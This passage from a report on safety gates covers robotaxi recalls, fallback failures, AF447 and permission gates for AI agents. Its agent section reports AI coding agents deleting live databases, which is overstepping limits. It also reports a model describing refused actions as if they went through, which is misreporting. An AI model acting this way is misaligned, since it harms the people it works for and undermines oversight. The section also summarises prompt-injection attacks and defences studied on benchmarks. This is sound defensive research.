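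The second cause shows how a gate differs from a planner that weighs penalties. If a planner assigns a penalty of 5 to entering a closed lane and 8 to staying behind a slow lorry that might brake suddenly, it will choose the closed lane. A gate would prohibit the closed lane, whatever the penalties for the alternatives. An absolute ban has a drawback, because an empty closed lane may occasionally be the only way to avoid a crash. Waymo's remedy gives construction zones a more appropriate priority over other hazards, which suggests that the software still weighs them against each other.

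The cars also failed to respond properly once they were inside construction zones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up even though there were construction signs and lights ahead and police in the distance. Waymo's June update makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved how its cars recognise these zones, took further steps to keep them out of planned ones, and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that enters one. Unlike the flood remedy, these measures change both how the car behaves and the limits the company sets.

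### Why the problem returned

The closed-lane incidents resumed in October. On November 5, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Waymo narrowed its operating scope on November 6 so that its cars would encounter fewer freeway closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through coned-off sections despite the updated software and the new operating limit (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026).

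On November 19, Waymo filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company attributes the entries to "unusual circumstances" and is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. "Unusual circumstances" is too vague to show which step failed.

On November 6, a Waymo encountered a different kind of closure, a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California Highway Patrol officers were driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, and the Waymo tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder. A traffic break may have no cones or signs, and the closure moves with the police. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo describes that improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A car that correctly determined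 that it was not in one might therefore not have used the improvement.

Waymo filed a second recall on November 19 because its cars could fail to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic. In the collision that led to the recall, something had temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer. A gate with hysteresis would keep the car stopped in that situation, since losing sight of an officer is not evidence that the road is clear. Waymo had completed the software update by November 6.

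NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier Waymo remedy failed. The company updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, and most of the violations now under review happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

### Three gates compared

Three parties can restrict a driverless taxi in California: the car's own software, the company that runs the fleet and the state's DMV.

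| | Car | Waymo | California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Seconds or less | Same day after the San Antonio flood; at least nine days after the first Phoenix event | Six days after the Burlingame closure |
| Information | Its own sensors and map | Forecasts, alerts and incidents from the whole fleet | Incident reports and the company's evidence |
| Extent of the restriction | One lane or manoeuvre | Certain roads and weather, or a whole city | Every freeway in the state |
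| Who restores permission | The software | Waymo | The DMV, after a review |

Of the three, only the car can respond to water or cones that nobody has reported. But it may detect them only when it is close, and its software may misjudge the same thing every time. Waymo can use a storm forecast hours before any camera could detect a flood, and it can restrict thousands of cars after one of them makes a mistake. But Waymo cannot tell from a forecast how deep the water will be on a particular street.

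The company also has to decide how much evidence justifies a restriction. Its committee began the Phoenix review nine days after the first event and one day after the next five. An earlier restriction might have prevented those five, but it would have closed roads to the fleet because of a single error.

The DMV acted more slowly and more broadly, and its order bars driverless Waymos from all California freeways, including those without roadworks. The main advantage is that Waymo cannot lift the order. In both April and May, Waymo withdrew permission for freeway driving and later restored it on its own judgement, and its cars then entered closed lanes again. Waymo now has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. This requirement resembles the independent confirmation that Oktenli proposes for weapons.

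Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets on the day of the order, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The public did not learn of the order until November 17.

California also has a much faster official gate for emergencies. Officials can send a company an electronic boundary, and its cars must leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This suits a fire or a flooded district, if someone notices the danger and sends the request. It is less useful for a traffic break, because a car at 65 mph covers about 3.5 km in two minutes and the closure is also moving.

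Clearing an area also requires cars that can keep driving. During a 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymos stopped in the middle of the street, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

### Waymo's safety record and the missing failure rate

The DMV found that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. According to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo's data show that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, and the company claims 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury.

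The safety record and the DMV's finding are compatible. A car that drives through an empty work zone adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though it could have killed a worker had one been in the lane. Average performance can also be good when performance in a rare condition is poor. Waymo has carried passengers on freeways only since November 2025, so its cars probably drove most of the 170 million driverless miles reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) on city streets.

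Raw crash counts are also a poor measure of the gates, because they depend on fleet size. Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California by November 19, according to *California to Waymo* (2026) in the truckers' magazine Land Line, but the company also runs by far the largest fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reported that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling.

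Calculating how often the gate fails at closed lanes requires knowing how many closures the cars approached. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or about 2.9 million in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The 11 incidents work out to about one in 260,000 trips, but most trips never went near a closed freeway lane. The gate failed at 1.1% of closures if the cars approached 1,000 of them, or about 0.01% if they approached 100,000.

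Twelve of the 13 events in the spring happened on two days, perhaps because cars with the same software met the same or similar closures. The 13 events therefore provide less information about the failure rate than 13 independent events would.

For the same reasons, we cannot tell from the counts whether the June update helped. There were 13 events in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn. By the autumn, Waymo had enlarged its fleet and begun freeway service in Austin, so its cars may have passed many more closures. The failure rate could have fallen a lot and still been too high for the DMV to accept.

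The recall records also leave out the times Waymo restricted its cars needlessly, so no one can use them to calculate how many safe trips it gave up for each dangerous one it prevented.

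## Is it safe for the system to stop or hand over control?

When a gate restricts an AI system, a fallback takes over some or all of the work, and it can cause harm too. The cost rule described earlier accounts for that harm only if the developer includes a figure for it. For a driverless car, the fallback is usually to stop or to hand over to a remote worker or a person on board.

### Stopping in traffic

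Stopping is safest before a trip begins, as in Waymo's 2026 weather pauses, because the car can wait in a depot, while a car that stops during a trip becomes an obstacle.

Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated what happens when a remotely driven car loses its radio link and brakes to a standstill with a human driver behind it. They took about 186,000 starting scenes from drone recordings of traffic on a straight city road. In the table, the driver behind brakes after the reaction time at 3.41 m/s², a rate between normal and emergency braking.

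| Reaction time of the driver behind | Collisions if the front car brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Collisions if it brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27% | 6% |
| 2 s | 49% | 19% |
| 2.5 s | 65% | 37% |

If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear car needs a gap as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h with a two-second reaction time, that is 28 metres, and many city drivers follow more closely. If the front car brakes half as hard as the rear car, a gap of about 7 metres is enough, but the front car then travels 57 metres with nobody steering before it stops, twice as far as under the harder braking.

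The percentages are shares of starting scenes, so they do not predict how often such crashes would happen on the road. The simulation leaves out how often links fail or another car is close behind, and it leaves out steering, so the driver behind cannot swerve. Brettin and colleagues aimed only to show that such crashes are plausible. They add that a driver can see fog or a red light ahead and prepare to brake, but cannot see that another car has lost its connection.

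Where the car stops also matters. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a safety response and partly blocked traffic, in one case on a ramp, according to *When Stopping Fails* (2026).

### Defining the domain by the ability to stop

Suppose a car reaches a construction site outside the ODD of its automated driving system, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car, and nobody designed the automated system to stop safely there. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* uses this example to show that remote driving can leave a car with no dependable fallback.

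The paper's solution is to limit the domain to conditions in which the vehicle can stop safely without the connection, even if the operator could drive well in other conditions. In the paper's example, the automated system can drive on a highway in dry weather, and a remote operator can take over in rain because the car can still stop safely by itself. Neither the system nor the operator can handle snow, so a regulator might allow the service in summer but not in winter.

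Under this rule, a developer no longer has to prove that the mobile network will never fail, but the operator cannot use remote driving for every situation the automation can't handle. The car also needs an on-board system that can stop it safely in all the permitted conditions, and the paper acknowledges that this would be a Level 4 system. So far, the proposal is a design argument that has not been tested on the road.

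The paper also distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state. A car may reach the least dangerous position available and still pose an unacceptable risk, for example when it stops just beyond a bend.

### The Baidu stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) reports that cars stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports several rear-end collisions, the kind of crash that Brettin and colleagues simulated.

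The only official explanation is the police's preliminary finding of a "system failure". Baidu had still not disclosed what failed by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Unofficial accounts mostly point to a communication failure. Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reported that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue" and that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also suspected a communication breakdown. 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were.

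If that account is correct, this was a gating event in which a monitor correctly detected that the cars had lost a required connection, and a rule disabled driving. The mistake would then be in the response. Stopping may have been acceptable for one car, but a hundred cars stopping together blocked main roads. If the driving software itself crashed, the cars stopped because they could no longer drive, and no gate was involved. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

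A draft of China's mandatory safety standard, completed in June, addresses the first possibility by requiring a car to manage with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. In August, users in Wuhan began to report that they could book the taxis again, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation before crossing. Waymo (2026) says that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The workers advise the cars but do not drive them (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

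At first, the cars crossed dark junctions and continued their trips, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of a later city hearing. By evening, more cars were meeting dark signals and asking for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion.

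City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some cars may have stopped away from dark signals. A video played at the hearing showed fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymos. Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

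Emergency services also struggled to reach Waymo. City dispatchers called its hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

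### Why the requests formed a backlog

A check that works for isolated cases can fail when many cars need it at once, as a simple queue shows. The numbers of workers and cars are Waymo's, and the rest are invented. Suppose each request takes two minutes to answer, and the car stands still until it gets a reply. The 70 workers can then answer 35 requests a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks about once every two hours, which produces 25 requests a minute. About 50 workers are busy, and a new request rarely waits.

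Then the lights fail in one city, and each of the 600 cars there asks for help 20 minutes after its last reply. Those cars send 30 requests a minute and the other 2,400 send 20, so 50 arrive each minute and the staff can answer only 35. The backlog at first grows by 15 a minute. It stops growing when so many cars are waiting that the rest send only 35 requests a minute. If *W* is the number of minutes between a request and its reply, this happens when

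600 / (20 + *W*) + 2,400 / (120 + *W*) = 35,

which gives a *W* of about 15.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout, once the queue is steady |
|---|---|---|
| Time from request to reply | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cars standing still in the affected city | About 10 of 600 | About 260 of 600 |
| Cars standing still elsewhere | About 40 of 2,400 | About 270 of 2,400 |

Cars in cities with working traffic lights are delayed too, because they share staff. Tests on single cars would not reveal the problem, since each request is reasonable and still takes only two minutes to answer. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages.

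To answer 50 requests a minute, the company in this example would need at least 100 workers. Alternatively, it could have the cars in the blackout send requests half as often, which would reduce the total to the 35 a minute that the staff can answer.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests and began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This is efficient because the answer is probably the same at most dark signals, so one message to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. Its safety depends on how often a worker would have told a car to wait. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency protocols and continue training first responders.

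Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that Waymo may have had too few people to answer requests for help and may also have managed the queue badly. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so if staff answered requests in order of arrival, they may have cleared a car to go while the one in front of it was still waiting. Smith also points out that remote help would have been impossible if the power cut had disabled all wireless communication.

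Smith wants J3016 to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. At present, a car that pauses in a traffic lane can be classed as Level 4. Smith argues that Level 3 may be more appropriate if a human driver would not have stopped there.

KQED reported after the March 2026 hearing that city supervisors doubted Waymo's promised changes were enough. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on first responders to move disabled cars.

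A quick answer from a remote worker can also be wrong. Every company that responded to a US Senate inquiry said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

### Handing control to a person on board

A person on board doesn't depend on a radio link, but has to understand the situation quickly. Brettin and colleagues cite reaction times of 2 to 2.5 seconds, but these are for people who are already driving. Someone who has been reading must also look up, find out what is happening and take the wheel. Even a fast response can be wrong. On Air France Flight 447, a pilot took control immediately after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft was close to stalling within a minute.

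An Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. BEA, the French accident investigator, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the aircraft's computers detected inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot and automatic thrust switched off, and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", which does not prevent pilots from raising the nose too far. The crew had to fly by hand with unreliable speed displays.

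| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the co-pilot at the controls takes over and raises the nose |
| 02:10:16 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 02:10:36 | The left speed display is correct again |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning sounds, and continues for 54 seconds; the pilot increases thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 02:11:42 | The captain returns from a rest break; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
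| 02:14:28 | The recordings end |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, the crew never identified the stall, and all 228 people on board died.

The monitor had correctly detected inconsistent airspeeds, but the crew was not prepared for the handover. No message clearly told them about the inconsistency. Neither co-pilot called for the procedure for this failure, which gave guidance on pitch and thrust. They had not practised it in flight at high altitude, or flying by hand there.

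The safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly diagnose the fault, and rated the loss of airspeed information as "major". BEA found that the accident did not support this assumption. Boeing made a similar mistake with MCAS when it expected pilots to respond within three seconds.

A second software rule made recovery harder by making a dangerous action appear to help. The stall warning needs a valid angle-of-attack reading, but the system rejects that reading when the measured speed is below 60 knots. The measured speed fell that low in the deep stall, so the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning restarted. BEA found that the pilot appeared to respond at least twice by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

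The initial speed errors lasted 29 seconds on the left display and no more than 61 seconds on the right. A restricted mode that held pitch and thrust steady for a minute might therefore have given the crew time to understand the fault. Turbulence would have made this harder, and the system would have needed a way to detect when the speed readings were reliable again.

Practice also affects how well people perform as a fallback. Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, studied trained remote drivers in Las Vegas. Vehicle control improved with experience up to 600 km, and average speed levelled off after about 400 km. Detailed training for the local domain also helped. They drove whole sessions, so the study did not measure sudden takeovers. But someone who takes control only when the automation reaches a limit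 will get much less practice, mostly in difficult conditions.

### When restriction reduces risk

A restriction reduces risk if continuing would cause more expected harm than the whole period of restriction. Let *H* be the expected harm from continuing, *T* the harm from the switch itself, *s* the harm per minute while the restriction lasts, *t* its length in minutes and *L* the harm from ending it. The gate should restrict the system when

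*H* > *T* + *st* + *L*.

Suppose crossing a dark junction without confirmation has an expected harm of 1, and waiting in the traffic lane adds 0.2 a minute. Assume that *T* and *L* are zero and that confirmation removes the danger of crossing. Asking for help is then safer if the reply takes less than five minutes. In the queue example, the harm from waiting is 0.4 on an ordinary evening, so asking reduces the risk, but during the blackout it is 3, so asking increases the risk. If the car could first pull over to a place where waiting adds only 0.02 a minute, the harm over 15 minutes would be 0.3, and asking would be safer even in the blackout.

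The developer can estimate *t* realistically only by testing what happens when the whole fleet needs the fallback at once. *T* depends on whether the fallback still works in the conditions that triggered it. For example, a remote operator cannot help if the connection is lost, and a pilot may lose control if nobody has explained which instrument failed. *T* also includes the danger to others, such as a driver following closely behind a car that brakes.

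*L* can be large if a car has stopped outside its domain. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a study of how vehicles leave a minimal risk condition, finds that a car on the hard shoulder can usually stay there while a remote operator decides what to do. If the car has stopped in a traffic lane, the operator may have to choose between leaving it in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. To avoid that choice, the developer has to set the limit so that the car begins to stop while it can still reach the shoulder.

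## Can software agents be gated by the state of their environment?

A language-model agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, such as those for searching files, sending emails or changing database records, and chooses each action based on the last result. *Planarian* (2026), a paper on managing agents' surroundings, defines an agent's environment as the files and running processes on its machine plus the state of the online services it can reach. A gate for such an agent has the same three steps as a gate for a car, but it classifies different conditions: whether a system is live or a test copy, whether data are sensitive, whether an incident is under way, and whether a record has changed since the agent read it.

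On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in one call to the hosting company Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging (test) environment, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent mistook a live system for a test copy, and no gate checked which of the two it was.

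Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used an older interface that deleted data immediately. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same kind of deletion. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through either interface.

In a similar accident in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted live data during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones and developing a planning-only mode.

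### Fixed and state-dependent permissions

An administrator usually gives a software account a fixed list of permitted resources and operations, so an account that may write to a bookings table can still do so during an outage. *AC4A* (2026), a system that enforces such lists for agents, leaves open how permissions should change during a session. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) defines access control to include the conditions for acting, as well as resources and operations. But these conditions have received little study. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with an agent's authority.

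Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done, which makes them harder to change safely. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent may delete objects A and B once each. The system holds two single-use permissions, the first for deleting B and the second for deleting A, and uses the first that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and has only the one for A left. It can no longer make the legitimate deletion of B, but it can make a forbidden second deletion of A.

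### An agent that maintains a database

Suppose an agent maintains a car rental company's bookings. It may read and write in normal operation, only read during an incident, and do nothing when the gate cannot verify the state. The gate reads five facts before each write:

| Fact | Source | Value needed to write |
|---|---|---|
| Which database the connection reaches | Hosting provider's records | The one assigned to the task |
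| Whether an incident is under way | Company's incident register and provider's status feed | None open |
| Whether the table holds sensitive data | Data catalogue | No, or a person has approved the write |
| Whether the record has changed | Revision number in the database | Same as when the agent read it |
| Age of the incident information | Time stamp and the gate's clock | Under 60 seconds |

Software can supply most of these facts directly. For example, Railway's *Incident Management* page lists an address where a program can fetch the current status of Railway's systems. That feed covers only Railway's faults, so the company also needs its own register.

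At 10:00, the agent reads a booking at revision 17 and prepares to change its return date. A clerk then edits the booking, creating revision 18, so the gate refuses the agent's write because it is based on old data. The agent reads the booking again, and its next write succeeds. At 10:20, an engineer opens an incident, and the gate now allows the agent only to read. At 10:30, the incident register stops responding. A minute later, the last status received from it is too old, so the gate blocks all the agent's actions. When the register is back and shows the incident as closed, an engineer restores the agent's permission to write.

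The gate must treat a failed reading differently from a negative answer. If the rule is "refuse when an incident is open" and the register returns nothing, the condition is not true, so a carelessly written gate would allow the write. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by permitting a call only if every relevant check runs without error.

A read-only mode can also block the repair. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which a service slows down after an update, and the remedy is to switch off a new feature or redirect traffic, both of which require write access. The restricted mode could therefore include a short list of reversible repairs that a person must approve. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less for agents that change configurations.

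Sankar and colleagues tested a permanent read-only mode on DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker supplies text meant to redirect the agent. Across five Qwen models, the mode reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks need no writes, and the agents completed as many of them as before.

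State-dependent permissions can avoid most of that loss. If the booking agent were read-only for 1% of its working time and lost tasks at the same rate during that time, its overall completion rate would fall by only about 0.4 percentage points. However, the restriction would protect it against attacks only during that 1%.

### Gates for an airline agent

In the benchmark τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The benchmark's airline tools carry out any correctly formed request, even one the policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on these tasks. In 78% of its failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error.

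The researchers added four gates, each a short program that inspects the proposed write and the current database. A gate either allows the call or rejects it with a reason, and never changes any data. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks completed on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test, and the true gain could be close to zero.

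To find needless restrictions, they compared the blocked writes with the benchmark's reference solutions:

| Rule | Writes blocked | Rightly | Needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Almost all the changes the baggage gate blocked were legitimate. A fixed program gives the same answer every time, so it also repeats its mistakes. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the benefit. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gates helped because the cancellation check uses the database rather than the customer's claims.

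An agent can still fail a task after a gate correctly blocks a call. In another case, GPT-4o-mini was repeatedly blocked by the same gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse on three tasks after the gates intervened. If a gate's program crashes, the gate lets the call through. This avoids needless restrictions, but it would be wrong for the database agent, which must do nothing when the state is unknown.

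Some of the improvement may come from the information a gate supplies. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested this on the same airline tasks with a larger model, Qwen3-235B. The model succeeded 39% of the time without help, 52% when the software displayed the relevant state, and 54% when a gate enforced it. Displaying the state brought most of the gain, but only the gate guaranteed that no write broke an encoded rule. A smaller model rarely attempted forbidden writes, and the gate made no difference to it.

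In a separate test of project tasks, that smaller model wrote about 70 of 86 refused actions as if they had gone through. When the software reported the refusal in the same turn, the model did this for none of 89.

### SecureGARD

*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) links actions to states through four relations. An action may *require* a state before it can run, *establish* or *invalidate* a state when it succeeds, or *observe* whether a state holds. For example, sending a confidential file requires a verified recipient, and looking up a contact observes whether an address is right.

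If Req(*x*) is the set of states that action *x* requires and *V* is the set of verified states, the missing ones are

*M* = Req(*x*) \ *V*.

The gate forbids an action that exceeds what the user authorised. Otherwise, the action is ready if *M* is empty and has to wait if it is not. The agent may look for the missing evidence while the action waits.

In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora. An email supplies an attacker's address and claims it is already verified. The gate does not accept that claim as fact, so it holds the action. The agent then looks Dora up in the contacts and finds a different address, so the gate forbids the original call.

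Xiong and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. All figures are percentages, without SecureGARD and then with it.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3 → 0 | 67.4 → 58.8 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.8 → 0 | 87.3 → 61.4 |
| ASB, GPT-4o-mini | 49.1 → 0 | 51.7 → 34.8 |
| ASB, Qwen3.8-Flash | 10.5 → 0 | 23.7 → 35.3 |
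| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 → 0 | 46.7 → 20.0 |
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.8-Flash | 2.2 → 0 | 73.3 → 26.7 |

No attack succeeded, but in five of the six settings the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one session in 1,000 contains an attack, then by the cost rule the trade is worthwhile in the first row if a successful attack is more than about 315 times as bad as a failed task. In the last row, a successful attack would have to be more than about 21,000 times as bad.

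The gate probably provided only a small part of the protection. SecureGARD also cleans the text that tools return before the agent reads it, and it altered that text in 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o-mini. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in only 38 runs. The gate stopped or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and the agent carried one out in 26, though none of these achieved the attacker's goal. When the researchers removed the state checks, only one attack in 477 runs succeeded (0.21%).

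### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a simpler design, a language for writing rules that each have a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, a rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that may get wet. The rule lets the robot water a houseplant, which is on the list, but stops it from pouring water on a laptop, which is not. A change in the environment, such as the start of rain, can also trigger a rule, and rules written in the language made a simulated car obey a 30 km/h limit in rain or fog.

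Without rules, the robot's agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a much smaller loss than in most of the SecureGARD tests. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so this does not show how the rules would handle a hazard that nobody had described. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from 25 examples, they caught 71% of the hazards in other cases.

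### How software differs from driving

A program can read a revision number exactly, whereas a car estimates visibility from noisy sensors. Software can also keep the state from changing between the check and the action, which a car cannot do with fog. If the database compares the revision number and writes the record in a single step, no clerk can edit the booking in between.

Even when a gate reads a record exactly, the record may be false, for example because someone labelled a live database "test". Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that if an attacker takes over a trusted address book, a gate can follow its rules and still approve the wrong recipient. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the state records behind their gate in the project-task test. With an average of 0.8 errors per project, the success rate fell from 98% to 72%, and with 6.5 errors it fell to 6%.

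The categories are also more open-ended than those in road taxonomies, long as those are. A software agent with command-line access can do almost anything the computer can do, so nobody can list the effects in advance. LEANGUARD blocks general shell commands for this reason, just as a restrictive operational design domain excludes any condition it does not list. These commands accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped during DTap attacks.

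Many software actions are hard to reverse. An agent cannot unsend an email, and a payment that times out may or may not have gone through. Agenra counts an attempt before the tool runs, so an agent with permission for one payment cannot pay twice after a time-out, but it also cannot retry a payment that failed. Developers can sometimes make the action reversible instead. Railway's 48-hour delay makes a wrong deletion much less harmful, which justifies a less strict gate under the cost rule.

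Agents also read text written by strangers, which gives attackers an easy way to manipulate a gate's inputs. If a model infers the state of the database from log messages and emails, an attacker can plant the sentence "the incident is over" in one of them. LEANGUARD and SecureGARD avoid this by accepting facts only from designated, structured sources.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Fixed rules are fast and repeatable, and planted text cannot create exceptions to them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules before deployment, then enforces them without a model. On the airline tasks, 234 of an unguarded agent's 353 writes broke the policy, compared with 3 of 116 with the gate. Compliant writes fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. Each gate decision takes microseconds. When a model instead read the whole conversation before each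 write, the average run took 74% longer.

The model's first drafts of the rules were unsafe to enforce. It turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. Automatic checks and a vote among repeated drafts left 10 of 79 candidate airline rules.

Even sound rules can be too rigid. In a banking test, the gate reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. One user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The gate refused because the rules allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. A person would look at the bill and judge whether it was genuine.

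The main argument for using a model as the classifier is that many relevant conditions have no database field, such as whether a message reveals someone's illness or whether a complaint describes an emergency. A model can interpret these, but a gate that enforces its judgement also enforces its mistakes. On PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from free text when a task is due, Zhang and colleagues found that such a gate lowered a smaller model's success from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due.

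Small error rates also add up over a long job. In the project-task test, a model matched each request to a step in the plan, and the gate relied on the match. Rewording the requests reduced accuracy from 100% to about 97.7%. That is about one mistake per 44-turn project, and the success rate fell from 100% to 78%. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to read text that an attacker may have written.

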